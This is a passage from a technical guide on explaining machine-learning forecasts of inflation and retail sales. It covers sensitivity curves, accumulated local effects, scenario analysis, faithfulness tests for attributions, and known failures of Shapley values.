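| 2.0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
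| 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2.25 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 4.0 |

The same forest can appear unresponsive to wages or very sensitive to them, depending on the size of the step and the starting point. The step should therefore match a change that could plausibly happen. A central bank preparing for the next data release could use the typical gap between the published wage figure and what forecasters expected. Scholbeck and colleagues also mention using one standard deviation of the input's past values. Repeating the calculation for many past quarters shows how often a step of that size crosses a dividing line.

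A single change does not show whether the forecast moved steadily or all at once. Scholbeck and colleagues propose a non-linearity measure that compares the model's path with a straight line between the two end points:

measure = 1 − (average squared gap from the straight line) / (average squared gap from the path's own mean)

A value of 1 means the path is straight. *fmeffects* (2023), which describes software for these calculations, treats a negative value as a sign of severe non-linearity, because a flat line at the mean would then fit the path better than the straight line does. For the toy formula, moving both inputs together from normal conditions to their current values gives 0.97. For the forest, moving w from 2 to 3 gives 0.41, so half the step would probably not produce half the change.

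### Curves over an input's whole range

An individual response curve extends the calculation to many values of one input. The analyst takes one case, such as the current quarter, and runs the model over a range of values for wage growth while keeping the other inputs fixed. In the toy model, the curve is a straight line with a slope of 0.8 for the current quarter and 0.5 for a quarter with normal energy prices.

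Partial dependence averages these curves over all past cases, which can hide effects that point in opposite directions. If energy was −8 in half the past quarters and −2 in the other half, the toy model's wage curves would slope down by 0.3 in the first group and up by 0.3 in the second. The partial dependence curve would be flat, and a reader would conclude that wages do not matter. Plotting the individual curves prevents this mistake.

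Like some Shapley methods, partial dependence ignores correlations between inputs. To calculate it at a high level of wage growth, the analyst sets wage growth to that level in every past quarter, including quarters with very low energy prices, even if the two have never occurred together.

*Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley, 2016) presents accumulated local effects, a method that keeps each case close to its real values. To measure the effect of wage growth, the analyst divides its range into narrow intervals. For each past quarter in an interval, the analyst runs the model twice, with wage growth set to the top and the bottom of the interval and the other inputs unchanged. The analyst averages the differences between the two forecasts within each interval, then adds up the averages from the lowest interval to the highest.

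A simpler alternative is to average the forecasts for past quarters with similar wage growth. This also avoids unrealistic cases, but it mixes in the effect of anything else that moved with wage growth. The table compares the three curves for the toy formula, assuming that energy has always been 1.5 times excess wage growth and that both average zero.

| Curve | Rise in forecast as w goes from 0 to 2 |
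|---|---|
| Partial dependence | 1.0 |
| Accumulated local effects | 1.3 |
| Average of quarters with similar wage growth | 2.2 |

The last curve includes the full contribution of energy prices. Partial dependence uses the slope at average energy prices, 0.5, even for high wage growth, which has only occurred with high energy prices. Accumulated local effects use the slope that applied at each level of wage growth, and this slope rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

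Apley tested partial dependence and accumulated local effects on artificial data with known effects. Two inputs were nearly equal in each of 200 cases, and the outcome was the first input plus the square of the second. For a decision tree with 100 final groups, partial dependence was badly wrong because it relied on predictions for combinations of inputs that did not appear in the data. Accumulated local effects came close to the true line for the first input and the true curve for the second. Apley then fitted neural networks to 50 new datasets with some noise in the outcome. Accumulated local effects were close to the truth every time, while many of the partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to be useful.

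The inputs did not interact in the true model used in those tests, but they do in the toy formula. Apley acknowledges that when inputs are correlated and interact strongly, it is unclear whether a single curve for one input means much. For the toy formula, an analyst would do better to draw separate wage curves for low, normal and high energy prices.

Accumulated local effects also take less computation. They need two model runs per past case, regardless of the number of intervals, while partial dependence on a grid of 50 values needs 50. However, García-García and colleagues note that the result is sensitive to the analyst's choice of intervals. If the intervals are too wide, the method again moves cases far from their real values, and if they are too narrow, each average uses only a few cases.

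### Scenarios that move several inputs

Changing one input by a large amount can produce a combination of values that no economy has ever had. García-García and colleagues give the example of sustained high inflation with zero interest rates and zero unemployment.

A joint scenario changes related inputs together. Suppose the energy index rises from 3 to 5. If wage growth stays at 2, the toy forecast rises from 4.2% to 5.0%. If similar energy price rises have usually come with half a point of extra wage growth, the analyst should also raise wage growth to 2.5, which brings the forecast to 5.5%. Of the 1.3-point rise, 0.8 comes from energy alone, 0.4 from wages alone, and 0.1 from the two rising together.

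Staff can base the changes to a model's inputs on a past episode, a statistical estimate of how the inputs move together, or economists' judgement. They also have to update every input that depends on the ones they change. If a model uses both this month's energy price and its three-month average, raising only this month's price makes the two inconsistent.

The European Central Bank used joint scenarios in March 2026, after the war in Iran disrupted energy supplies. *Navigating energy shocks* (Lagarde, 2026) explains that the scenarios varied the intensity of the shock, its duration, and how far it spread through the economy. Inflation was almost one percentage point above the main projection for 2026 in the adverse scenario, and almost three points above it for 2027 in the severe one. Lagarde, the bank's president, called the scenarios illustrations, not forecasts.

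A scenario also needs a model that can respond differently to large changes than to small ones. *Forecasting inflation amid high volatility* (Banbura, Bobeica and colleagues, 2025) describes a model of euro area energy inflation in which commodity prices affect consumer prices more strongly when commodity prices are already high.

### Checks for validators

Response curves let a validator compare the model's behaviour with economic reasoning before anyone relies on it. The validator can start with the sign of the response. Higher wage growth should normally raise the inflation forecast, so the validator increases wage growth by a realistic amount in every past quarter and looks for cases where the forecast falls. In the toy model, this happens when the energy index is below −5. A wrong sign does not prove an error, since the other inputs may already contain part of the expected effect.

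A forecast can move in the expected direction for one change in an input and in the wrong direction for another, so the validator should also check that the whole response curve is monotonic, meaning it never reverses direction. Random forests often produce small dips by chance. A bank could tolerate a dip of 0.02 percentage points in an inflation forecast and investigate a dip of 0.5 points, as long as it sets the limit before seeing the curves.

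The size of the response is harder to judge, but a rough calculation helps. If labour makes up 60% of firms' costs, firms pass on all of any increase, and productivity is unchanged, one extra point of wage growth raises inflation by about 0.6 points. The toy model's current slope is 0.8, and the developer should be able to explain why it is larger, such as workers and firms reacting to each other's increases, or else treat the slope as doubtful.

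To find jumps, the validator moves each input by a small amount, such as the usual revision to the published figure, and records the largest change in the forecast. If revising wage growth from 2.25 to 2.35 raises the forecast by 0.4 points, as in the forest above, the bank might change its message because of a rounding difference. Averaging the forecast over several nearby input values would reduce the problem.

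The last check tests inputs beyond the range of the training data. Scholbeck and colleagues trained a random forest on values of x between −5 and 5, where the outcome was x² plus noise. For one-unit steps that ended above 5, the forest's responses became irregular and unusable. Between x = 5 and x = 6, the true outcome rises by 11, but a standard forest's forecast does not change, because it has no dividing lines beyond its data. Such a forest would treat a record energy price as if it only matched the previous record. The toy formula has the opposite weakness. Its last term keeps growing, so the formula gives 19% inflation at w = 10 and e = 10. Staff should mark the training range on every response curve and use another model for scenarios outside it.

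### Why a sensitivity is not the effect of a policy

A model can pass all these checks and still be wrong about the effect of a policy. Central banks raise interest rates when they expect inflation, so high rates often come before high inflation in the data. A forecasting model may learn that higher rates predict higher inflation, which could improve its forecasts. A policymaker who mistook the forecast's response to rates for the effect of rates on inflation would cut rates to bring inflation down. Retailers face the same problem with promotions, as Iyer's artificial stores showed. They can test a promotion in randomly chosen stores and compare sales, but a central bank cannot run that experiment with a national interest rate.

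The cause of a change in an input also matters. Lane (2026), in *Analytical perspectives on energy supply shocks*, notes that oil prices can rise because the world economy is growing, which supports activity in Europe, or because supply has fallen, which weakens it. Two supply shocks can also affect inflation differently. ECB staff simulated a regional and a global energy shock, each of which raised the EU's energy price by 10% on impact. Prices other than energy added about 0.4 percentage points to inflation cumulatively after the regional shock and 1.5 after the global one, because the global shock also made imported goods more expensive. Lane describes these figures as a worst case in some respects, because the model makes oil and gas very hard to replace. A forecasting model whose only energy input was the European price would give the same response to both shocks.

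People may also change their behaviour when policy changes. In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas argued that relationships estimated under one policy may not hold under another, which is now called the Lucas critique. Suppose a model learned how energy prices affect inflation from decades when the central bank always raised interest rates after a large energy shock. Workers who expected that response had less reason to ask for higher pay. If the bank announced that it would ignore energy shocks, pay demands could rise, and the model would then underestimate inflation. Adding more data from the old policy would not correct this.

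Responses can also change without a new policy. When ECB staff re-estimated how oil supply shocks affect the economy, using data from 2003 onwards instead of from 1985, the effects appeared somewhat weaker. Europe now uses less oil for each euro of output. According to Reuters' *ECB chief economist sees persistent impact on inflation from Iran war*, Lane also said that the non-linear effects of the 2026 shock differed from those four years earlier.

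### The ECB study of large energy shocks

Economists estimate causal effects with impulse responses, which trace what happens to inflation, month by month, after an unexpected event such as a cut in energy supply. An impulse response allows wages, producer prices and other variables to react, whereas a local sensitivity holds them fixed. It requires an identified model, which has enough assumptions to separate an energy shock from other changes, such as a rise in demand.

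Bobeica, Holton and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of large shocks! A non-parametric structural inflation model*, combined this approach with machine learning. Their model uses ten monthly euro-area variables from January 1996 to November 2024, including consumer prices, producer prices and energy commodity prices. A linear part captures most of the month-to-month persistence, and an ensemble of small trees captures what the linear part misses. To identify an energy shock, Bobeica and colleagues assumed that it raises energy prices, producer prices and consumer prices in the same month and lowers consumer confidence. This assumption largely determines the direction of the effect on inflation, and the model estimates its size.

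They compared shocks of one, two and three standard deviations, dividing each response by the size of the shock. A linear model would give the same result for all three, but in their model small shocks had no significant effect on inflation and large ones had a disproportionately strong effect. This may be because changing prices is costly, so firms absorb a small cost increase but pass on a large one.

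Some of the disproportion arises before firms set consumer prices. A shock of one standard deviation raised the annual growth rate of energy commodity prices by about 2 percentage points on impact, while a shock three times as large raised it by about 71 points, or about 29 times as much. The response was most non-linear in these early stages and less so in consumer prices. This does not imply that each extra 10% on energy prices adds more to inflation than the last.

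In tests from 2009 to 2024, the model's density forecasts scored 2% to 16% better than those of an advanced linear model, depending on the horizon and on which part of the distribution the score emphasised. This supports using a non-linear model but, as with the Bank of England's block model, accuracy cannot confirm the economic assumptions. The Lucas critique also applies to impulse responses, since they come from data produced under past policies.

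Lagarde cited the study in March 2026 when setting out how the ECB would respond to the new energy shock. The bank could "look through" a small, short-lived shock by leaving interest rates alone, but a larger, more persistent one would strengthen the case for raising them. To apply this rule, staff have to estimate the shock's size and cause, which they cannot read directly from the rise in energy prices.

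## Testing whether attributions match the model

A forecasting team can check an attribution against the model's behavior. If wages have a larger attribution than energy prices, removing the wage data should usually change the forecast more. The team can test this by deleting inputs in order of importance and measuring how the forecast changes. It can also add an input with a known effect to see whether the attribution reflects it, scramble the model to see whether the attribution changes, or repeat the attribution to see how much it varies. Any of these tests can expose a bad attribution, but passing all of them does not prove that an attribution is correct.

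### Deleting and inserting inputs

In a deletion test, the analyst ranks the inputs by their attributions and replaces them with their reference values one at a time, starting with the most important. An insertion test starts with every input at its reference value and restores the actual values in the same order. In both tests, if the ranking is good, the forecast changes most in the early steps.

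The toy formula gives 4.2% at current values and 2% at the reference input. Its Shapley values are 1.3 percentage points for wages and 0.9 for energy, so wages go first.

| Order | Forecast after deleting one input | Forecast after inserting one input |
|---|---|---|
| Wages first | 2.6% | 3.0% |
| Energy first | 3.0% | 2.6% |
| Average of both orders | 2.8% | 2.8% |

The Shapley ranking beats the average order by 0.2 points in each test. When the model has many inputs, the analyst averages this gap over all the steps.

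The tests come from image recognition, where researchers blank out pixels and measure how fast a classifier's confidence falls. Forecasts are harder to score because some inputs raise them and others lower them. In *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, Hama, Mase and Owen (2022) rank inputs by signed attribution and measure the area between the forecast's path and a straight line joining its two ends. A random order scores zero on average if inputs don't interact, but may not if they do. In the toy example, the line passes through 3.1% at the halfway point, while random orders average 2.8%. Analysts should therefore compare with random orders as well as the line.

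A pass shows that the ranking predicts the model's response to deletions better than chance does, but the test doesn't measure whether the contributions are the right size. Attributions of 2.1 points for wages and 0.1 for energy would produce the same ranking and the same score as the Shapley values of 1.3 and 0.9. Infidelity, a measure included in Sarpong and Commey's survey, can distinguish the two pairs. It is the average squared difference between the change that the attributions imply and the change that occurs. Over the three possible deletions in the toy example (wages, energy or both), it is 0.06 for the Shapley values and 0.49 for the other pair.

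A correct attribution can also score worse than another ranking on a deletion or insertion test. Suppose three inputs would add 3, 2 and 1 points on their own, but the first two overlap and add only 3.5 together. Their Shapley values are 2.25, 1.25 and 1. Inserting them in that order brings the total increase in the forecast to 3, then 3.5, then 4.5 points. Swapping the last two gives 3, 4 and 4.5, which scores better because the forecast rises sooner. Hama and colleagues use an example of this kind to show that Shapley values and insertion scores measure related but different things.

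### The grocery sales study

Kechyn ran both tests on 30 series drawn at random from the grocery forecaster's 174,685, without filtering by sales or promotions. For each series, Kechyn ranked the positions in the 90-day input window and compared that ranking with a random order.

| | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap against random order | 0.217 | 0.271 |
| Standard deviation across series | 0.24 | 0.44 |
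| 95% interval for the average gap | 0.13 to 0.31 | 0.10 to 0.44 |
| Average gap over five random seeds | 0.216 to 0.263 | 0.269 to 0.284 |

Chance is very unlikely to explain either average gap, but in both tests the spread across series is larger than the average gap. If the gaps follow a bell curve, the ranking does worse than random order in about 18% of series in the deletion test and 27% in the insertion test. Kechyn therefore claims that the method is faithful across the panel as a whole, not for every series. A merchant looking at the explanation for one product cannot tell whether its ranking does better or worse than random order.

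It is also unclear which of the paper's two attribution methods the study tested. The main one reveals groups of inputs, such as the seasonal pattern, the recent trend and promotions, in a fixed order and records how much the forecast changes each time. The other is a gradient-based form of SHAP that scores each position separately. The caption of the results chart names the main method, but the test appears to rank by gradient-based SHAP, because it ranks single positions and its five seeds control a random SHAP background, which the main method does not need.

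If so, the gaps are not evidence for the group contributions a merchant would see. Kechyn had rejected gradient-based SHAP for that purpose because adding up its scores could give promotions a share of almost zero for an item that was nearly always on promotion. The main method would be easy to test directly, since three groups have only six possible orders and the analyst could try them all.

Random order is a weak control. The window has 180 positions, 90 for sales and 90 for promotions. If the network relies mostly on recent sales, an analyst could beat random order by ranking the days from newest to oldest, without looking at the network. Simple rules like this one, or ranking inputs by their distance from the reference input, make better controls.

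*NVExplain* (Li, Ravikiran and Gautam, 2026) applied a stricter test to a pretrained forecasting model by replacing the top-ranked lags with the average of the data. An explanation passed at a forecast horizon only if this changed the forecast by a minimum amount, and by clearly more than replacing random or bottom-ranked lags did. Random rankings still passed at 7% to 17% of horizons, depending on the dataset, while the paper's own method passed at 67% to 99%. Some of the method's success may come from the general rule that recent data matter more, because its formula discounts older changes by design and the comparison did not include a plain newest-to-oldest ranking.

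### When deletion produces strange data

Deletion scores are a popular way to compare attribution methods. In *GroupSegment-SHAP*, Kim and Park (2026) propose computing Shapley values for blocks of data, each covering a group of related variables over a stretch of time. They compared this method with five other SHAP methods on four datasets by replacing the highest-ranked values with averages and measuring how much the model's error grew. Scores are comparable only within a row.

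| Dataset | GroupSegment-SHAP | Best of the other five | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone motion sensors | 3.955 | 3.453 | 15% |
| Electricity transformer | 26.524 | 24.411 | 9% |
| Heart recordings | 0.171 | 0.132 | 30% |
| S&P 500 returns | 0.0000594 | 0.0000370 | 61% |

All four leads were statistically significant, and the method also came first with two other types of neural network.

However, the error may grow because the deleted values were important or because the altered data is unlike anything the model was trained on. Replacing a week of grocery sales with zeros, for example, gives the network a week in which nothing sold. Replacing a promotion record of 0 or 1 with its average, say 0.2, gives it a value that never occurs. Sarpong and Commey cite research in which this mismatch with the training data could account for all of an attribution's apparent faithfulness.

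Kim and Park also tried zeros and random noise as replacements instead of averages, which lowered their score on the transformer data by less than 5%. But all three replacements ignore the surrounding data, so they can produce unrealistic inputs.

The result reversed when Zhao and colleagues used a more realistic replacement for deleted values. They ranked input values by Shapley values for the forecast error, using three datasets, three types of model and three training runs of each, and compared this ranking with two simpler ones. PAX-TS changes the data around one position at a time and measures the effect on the forecast, while leave-one-out removes a single value and measures the effect on the error. They scored the same rankings twice, first replacing deleted values with averages and then with estimates based on the remaining data.

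| Replacement for deleted values | Shapley ranking beats PAX-TS | Shapley ranking beats leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|
| Averages | 24 of 27 runs | 26 of 27 runs |
| Estimates from the remaining data | 3 of 27 runs | 11 of 27 runs |

Poor estimates do not seem to explain the reversal. The estimates for one dataset were worse than plain averages in 22 of 72 checks, but even with that dataset excluded, the Shapley ranking beat leave-one-out in only 5 of 18 runs.

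Realistic replacement does not give the "true" score either, because it measures what an input adds to the others. If energy prices have always been 1.5 times excess wage growth, an analyst who deletes the wage figure and estimates it from energy prices gets the original value back, and the forecast does not change. Zhao and colleagues' Shapley values measure something different, because the team calculated them with averages, which breaks the correlations between inputs. A team's main test should therefore use the same replacement rule as its attribution method, with a second rule as a check. If the results differ, the team should report both.

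*Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (2026) ranks the inputs once, then repeats the deletion with different replacements for the deleted inputs, using random and reversed orders as controls. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) measures how the choice of replacement changes the scores of image explanations.

A real case can also serve as the reference input. To explain house prices in Bangalore, Hama and colleagues paired each house with another that differed in at least 12 of 38 inputs but was otherwise similar, which reduced the number of impossible combinations of inputs. For an inflation forecast, the reference would be a past quarter that resembles the current one.

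### Retraining after deletion

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proposed a test called remove and retrain, which avoids testing a model on data unlike the data it was trained on. The analyst ranks the inputs for every case in the training and test data, deletes the highest-ranked ones (the top 10%, for example), and trains a new model on the altered training data. The new model has therefore already been trained on data with gaps when it is tested. If its accuracy falls much further than after random deletions, the ranking probably identified useful inputs. The paper repeats the training five times for each method and each share of deleted inputs, so comparing four methods at five shares would take 100 training runs.

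The main flaw is that retraining produces a different model from the one the team wants to explain. Suppose again that energy prices have always been 1.5 times excess wage growth, and that the deployed model, 2 + 1.1w, uses only wages. After the analyst deletes wages and retrains, the new model learns 2 + 0.73e and forecasts just as well. The analyst would conclude that wages were unimportant, even though they were the deployed model's only input.

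According to work cited in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023), the accuracy a retrained model can reach depends on how much information the remaining data contain about the outcome. Remove and retrain therefore tests the data more than it tests a particular model. It is better suited to choosing which data to buy than to explaining a forecast.

The pattern of deletions can also leak information to the retrained model. If an attribution ranks the promotion record highly only in weeks with a promotion, the analyst deletes it only in those weeks, and the retrained model can learn that a missing record means a promotion.

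### Planting a known effect

A planted-effect test compares attributions with a known effect, which real data lack. The team adds an artificial input to the past data, changes the outcomes by a known amount whenever that input changes, retrains the model, and checks whether the attribution recovers the effect.

In *Faithful and Interpretable Explanations for Complex Ensemble Time Series Forecasts*, Zhao and Ma (2025) used this test on daily Walmart sales for 70 store-department combinations. Their forecasts came from an ensemble of complete models. To explain the ensemble, they trained a simpler LightGBM model, called a surrogate, to imitate its forecasts and applied TreeSHAP to the surrogate. When they planted a price effect, the correlation between the attributions and the true effect was 0.961.

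That is a strong result for the surrogate, but it does not test the ensemble. Zhao and Ma describe retraining only the surrogate on the altered data. Whether the surrogate's explanation applies to the ensemble depends on how closely the surrogate imitates it, and the imitation was worse for series that were hard to predict. By their measure, 94% of the store–department series were predictable, compared with 16% of individual products. The surrogate is therefore likely to match the ensemble less closely for a grocer who orders individual products.

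Correlation also ignores scale. In the paper's example, a $1 price rise cuts demand by 10 units for one product and 5 for another. Attributions of −5 and −2.5 would be perfectly correlated with those effects but half the correct size. Analysts should also report the slope of the attributions against the true effects, which would be 0.5 here and should be close to 1.

Zhao and Ma warn that the test mainly validates the effect of the planted input on its own. It may miss errors in how the method handles interactions among the original inputs, and they advise caution in extending the result to those inputs. A team can partly address this by planting an interaction, such as a promotion that adds 20 units on weekdays and 40 at weekends. The team must first work out the correct attribution, because the way to divide an interaction depends on the method and the reference input.

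The team should check what the model learned before judging the attribution. Iyer's neural network, for example, overestimated promotional lift, so a faithful attribution would be too large by the same factor, and one that matched the true lift would be wrong about the network. The team should change the planted input, measure how much the forecast changes, and compare the attribution with that change.

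Which method scores best can depend on the shape of the planted effects. Kim and Park planted effects in synthetic data and measured overlap, the number of values that are both highlighted and truly relevant, divided by the number that are either. Their method, GroupSegment-SHAP, averaged 0.403, and the next-best method averaged 0.324. They caution that this comparison may favour their method, because they planted the effects in the same kind of blocks it uses as units.

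Zhao and colleagues planted a different pattern, in which two inputs each mattered for only three time steps, centred on steps 9 and 17. GroupSegment-SHAP placed the centres at 13.0 and 11.5 and did not rank the two inputs highest. Zhao and colleagues' own method, which scores every value separately, placed the centres at 9.4 and 16.4. Both this test and Kim and Park's suit the methods of the researchers who designed them. A team should therefore plant effects like those it expects in its own data, such as a promotion that lifts sales for a week.

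Planted inputs are often unrelated to the real ones, which makes them easy to detect. For a harder test, Zhao and colleagues planted two noisy copies of one signal, with a correlation of 0.98, and measured how much accuracy the model lost without either copy. Leave-one-out attributed only 50% of that loss to the pair, because the model could still use one copy when the other was left out. Shapley values for single data points attributed 104% of the loss to the pair. But when the team treated each variable's whole history as one input, even exact Shapley values attributed 347% to it.

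### Scrambling the model

Some explanations depend more on the input data than on the model, which a randomisation test can detect. The analyst replaces a neural network's weights with random numbers, either all at once or layer by layer, and runs the attribution again. If the explanation hardly changes, it cannot be describing what the network learned. When researchers tried this on image classifiers, two methods, guided backpropagation and deconvolution, failed. Some of the explanations in that study looked much like the output of a program that finds edges in pictures.

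A tree ensemble has no weights to randomise, but an analyst can shuffle the past outcomes among the dates and refit the trees. Shuffling should remove any real relationship between the inputs and the outcomes, so the refitted trees' attributions come from chance patterns. If wages had attributions of up to 0.4 points across 20 forests fitted to shuffled outcomes, an attribution of 0.3 points in the real forest would deserve little attention.

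Analysts can compare two sets of attributions using cosine similarity, which is 1 when the sets are proportional and close to 0 when they are unrelated. In one of Sarpong and Commey's example reports, a value below 0.1 is a pass. The comparison should keep the attributions' signs, because an input far from its reference value tends to get a large attribution, positive or negative, from almost any set of weights.

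Sarpong and Commey call these checks necessary but not sufficient. A program that gave random numbers as explanations would pass them, because its output would change every time.

### Putting error bars on attributions

A team could detect that program by repeating the attribution. The team can vary the random seed, the reference input or the model, and a change in the attributions means something different in each case.

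Variation between seeds is a calculation error, which more sampling reduces. Zhao and colleagues sampled 64 input orders and their reverses for each of nine combinations of dataset and model. The typical error in a single attribution was under 4% in eight cases and 26% in the ninth, a network that forecast exchange rates. A sample size that works for one model may be too small for another.

Changing the reference input changes what an attribution measures, so analysts should show the results for each reference separately, and say whether the ranking of features changes, rather than average them into one error bar. Kim and Park varied the background data ten times and found that GroupSegment-SHAP's attributions stayed very similar, while KernelSHAP's varied most. But they used only one test case per dataset, and block attributions vary less partly because each block combines many values.

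Retraining shows how much an explanation depends on the particular fitted model. The team refits the model perhaps 20 times with new seeds and resampled data, drawing blocks of consecutive months to preserve the order within each block. It then explains the same forecast with each version. Suppose wages contribute 1.3 points on average, and 90% of the versions give between 0.7 and 1.8. If rerunning the explanation method on a single model with ten different seeds changes the result by only 0.05 points, using more samples in that method will not narrow the range.

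The range shows how different the explanation could have been with an equally reasonable model, as with Montes-Galdón's two networks, whose attributions for money and credit differed. It does not mean that the deployed model's own attribution is uncertain by that much. Sarpong and Commey consider it an unsolved problem how to carry training uncertainty into attributions, so a report should say exactly what the team varied. Narrow error bars also don't prove that attributions are faithful to the model, because a method that always gave every input an equal share would be perfectly stable.

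### A test protocol and reporting table

In their reporting checklist, Sarpong and Commey ask for at least one randomisation check, one measure of faithfulness and one of stability. The protocol below goes further and starts with the tests that take the least work, so a team can stop early if the attribution fails.

1. Fix the model, attribution method, reference input and pass marks before seeing any results. Draw the test cases at random. For a large retail panel, 300 series would show the share that the ranking explains worse than random order to within about 5 percentage points, compared with about 16 for a sample of 30.
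2. Run the attribution software on a linear model, where the coefficients give the correct attributions (with correlations broken).
3. Scramble the model and compare the attributions.
4. Repeat the attribution with new seeds, and increase the sample size until the main inputs keep their order.
5. Run deletion and insertion tests with two replacement rules. Use random, newest-to-oldest and largest-distance orders as controls.
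6. Plant one simple effect and one interaction, and confirm that the retrained model has learned them.
7. Refit the model at least 20 times and calculate error bars.

An attribution that fails step 2 or 3 should not go to decision-makers. If it fails only step 7, the team can still use it to describe the deployed model, but should not present it as a finding about the economy or the market. The pass marks in the table are judgements, and a validator could justify different ones.

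| Test | What to report | Suggested pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Largest difference from the correct attribution | Under 1% of the forecast's distance from the reference forecast |
| Scrambled model | Average cosine similarity over 20 scrambled versions | Between −0.1 and 0.1 |
| Seeds | Number of samples; standard deviation of each main attribution | Under 5% of the attribution |
| Reference inputs | Attributions for each reference input, side by side | None; explain any change in ranking |
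| Deletion and insertion | Average gap against each control, spread across cases, share of cases below zero, both replacement rules | 95% interval above zero against every control; under 10% of cases below zero against random order |
| Size of contributions | Infidelity, and the deletions used to calculate it | At least 50% lower than with equal shares for all inputs |
| Planted effects | Correlation and slope against the model's measured response | Correlation above 0.9; slope between 0.8 and 1.2 |
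| Retrained models | Range containing 90% of the versions, for each main input | Range excludes zero for any input named as a driver |

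## Known ways in which attributions fail

A team can calculate an attribution correctly, run every test in that protocol on it and still draw a false conclusion from it. Often the attribution measures something other than what the team wants to know. Correlated inputs, the time dimension of the data, or a model built to look harmless can also lead to false conclusions.

### Questions an attribution cannot answer

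Suppose two models forecast inflation from excess wage growth, w, alone. Both forecast 2% at w = 0 and 3% at w = 2. Model A's forecast rises in a straight line, while model B's rises to 3.5% at w = 1.5 and then falls. Any method whose shares add up to the change in the forecast between w = 0 and w = 2 must attribute 1 percentage point to wages in both models. But a little more wage growth from w = 2 would raise A's forecast and lower B's, and nobody could tell this from the attribution.

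*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022) proves that the problem extends to models with many inputs. Its theorems cover attribution methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. Complete means that the attributions add up to the difference between the forecast and the reference forecast. Linear means that adding two models together also adds their attributions. The theorems also assume a moderately rich class of models, whose models can bend enough to change the response near the current inputs and offset the change elsewhere, a condition neural networks easily meet.

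Under these assumptions, no rule that uses the attribution to decide whether the forecast would rise or fall can be guaranteed to do better than random guessing. If a rule is guaranteed to detect a falling forecast 80% of the time, it can be guaranteed to detect a rising one at most 20% of the time, which is no better than guessing "fall" at random 80% of the time. The same limit applies to using attributions to find out whether a model relies on a spurious input, or to advise a rejected loan applicant on what to change.

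These are worst-case results, so SHAP can still do better than random guessing on some models. For a linear model, for example, dividing an input's attribution by the input's distance from its reference value gives the exact slope. But in experiments on eight datasets, Bilodeau and colleagues found results close to random guessing on some tasks.

Later papers sometimes misstate the theorems. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) says they prove that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but Shapley values have both properties. Sarpong and Commey conclude that disagreement between methods is mathematically unavoidable, but the theorems concern what a user can infer from an attribution, not whether two methods agree.

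A team can answer many of these questions by running the model. Bilodeau and colleagues advise first defining the question precisely, after which repeated runs can outperform more complex attribution methods. For example, to find out whether the forecast decreases between w = 2 and w = 3, the team could run the model at steps of 0.1. If the slope never exceeds 2, rising or falling, the forecast stays within 0.1 points of its value at the nearest tested point. With a forest, the team can instead test each interval between the dividing lines.

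Direct testing takes a lot of computation when many inputs change at once, because ten values for each of 20 inputs make 10²⁰ combinations. Random sampling gives a partial answer. If a one-point rise in wage growth never lowers the forecast in 300 randomly drawn cases, the team can be 95% confident that it lowers the forecast in fewer than 1% of such cases. A rare exception could still exist, perhaps in the conditions that matter most.

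### Irrelevant inputs with large Shapley values

Shapley values can also give credit to an input that does not affect the current forecast. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) illustrates this with a small regression tree that has two inputs, each either 0 or 1.

| First input | Second input | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
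| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both inputs are currently 1. The first input alone determines the forecast, because the forecast is 1 whenever that input is 1. The reference forecast is 0.75, the average of all four forecasts. If the first input goes first, it raises the expected forecast from 0.75 to 1. If it goes second, it lowers the expected forecast from 1.25 to 1. The two changes cancel, so its Shapley value is zero. The second input adds 0.5 if it goes first and nothing if it goes second, so its Shapley value is 0.25, the full difference between the forecast and the reference.

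Huang and Marques-Silva published the first examples of Shapley values misrepresenting which inputs are relevant to a prediction in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023). They call an input relevant if it belongs to some smallest set of inputs whose current values guarantee the prediction. Their examples use exact Shapley values, so sampling error cannot be the cause. Later that year, *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proved that for any number of yes-or-no inputs from four upwards, there is a function for which an irrelevant input has the largest Shapley value.

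Those examples were classifiers and could be seen as contrived. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) extends them to regression by replacing the first two forecasts in the table with 1 − 6α and 1 + 2α. The relevant input then always gets a score of zero and the irrelevant one gets α, which can be as large as the designer likes. The paper also presents smooth models with the same fault, so the jumps in a tree are not the cause. These proofs show that such models exist, but how often they occur among models trained on real data is still an open question.

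The Shapley values correctly describe how each input's value moves the expected forecast away from 0.75, averaged over both orders of the inputs, but they mislead anyone who reads a zero as "this input does not matter here". Choosing a different reference does not necessarily help. If the reference is the case where both inputs are 0, the irrelevant input gets 1.0 and the relevant one gets 0.5.

An analyst can detect the problem by looking at the separate orders before averaging them. If the first input adds 0.25 in one order and subtracts 0.25 in the other, it clearly affects the forecast. Changing each input directly also reveals the problem, since changing the first moves the forecast from 1 to 1.5, while changing the second leaves it at 1.

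*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) traces the failure to the choice of v(S), the value the method assigns to each set of inputs, and not to Shapley's formula. The proposed replacement sets v(S) to 1 if fixing the inputs in S at their current values guarantees the prediction, and to 0 otherwise. *The Explanation Game* (2025) develops a way to calculate the resulting scores. In the example, the first input gets 1 and the second gets 0, as it should.

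Létoffé and colleagues compared the corrected scores with ordinary SHAP scores for classifiers trained on ten tabular datasets and one set of handwritten digits. They measured how well the two rankings of inputs matched, giving most of the weight to the top three. The average match ranged from 0.84 on a small flower dataset to 0 on the digits, where 1 is a perfect match. They conclude that there is essentially no correlation between the two, which is fair for most of the datasets but not for the flowers.

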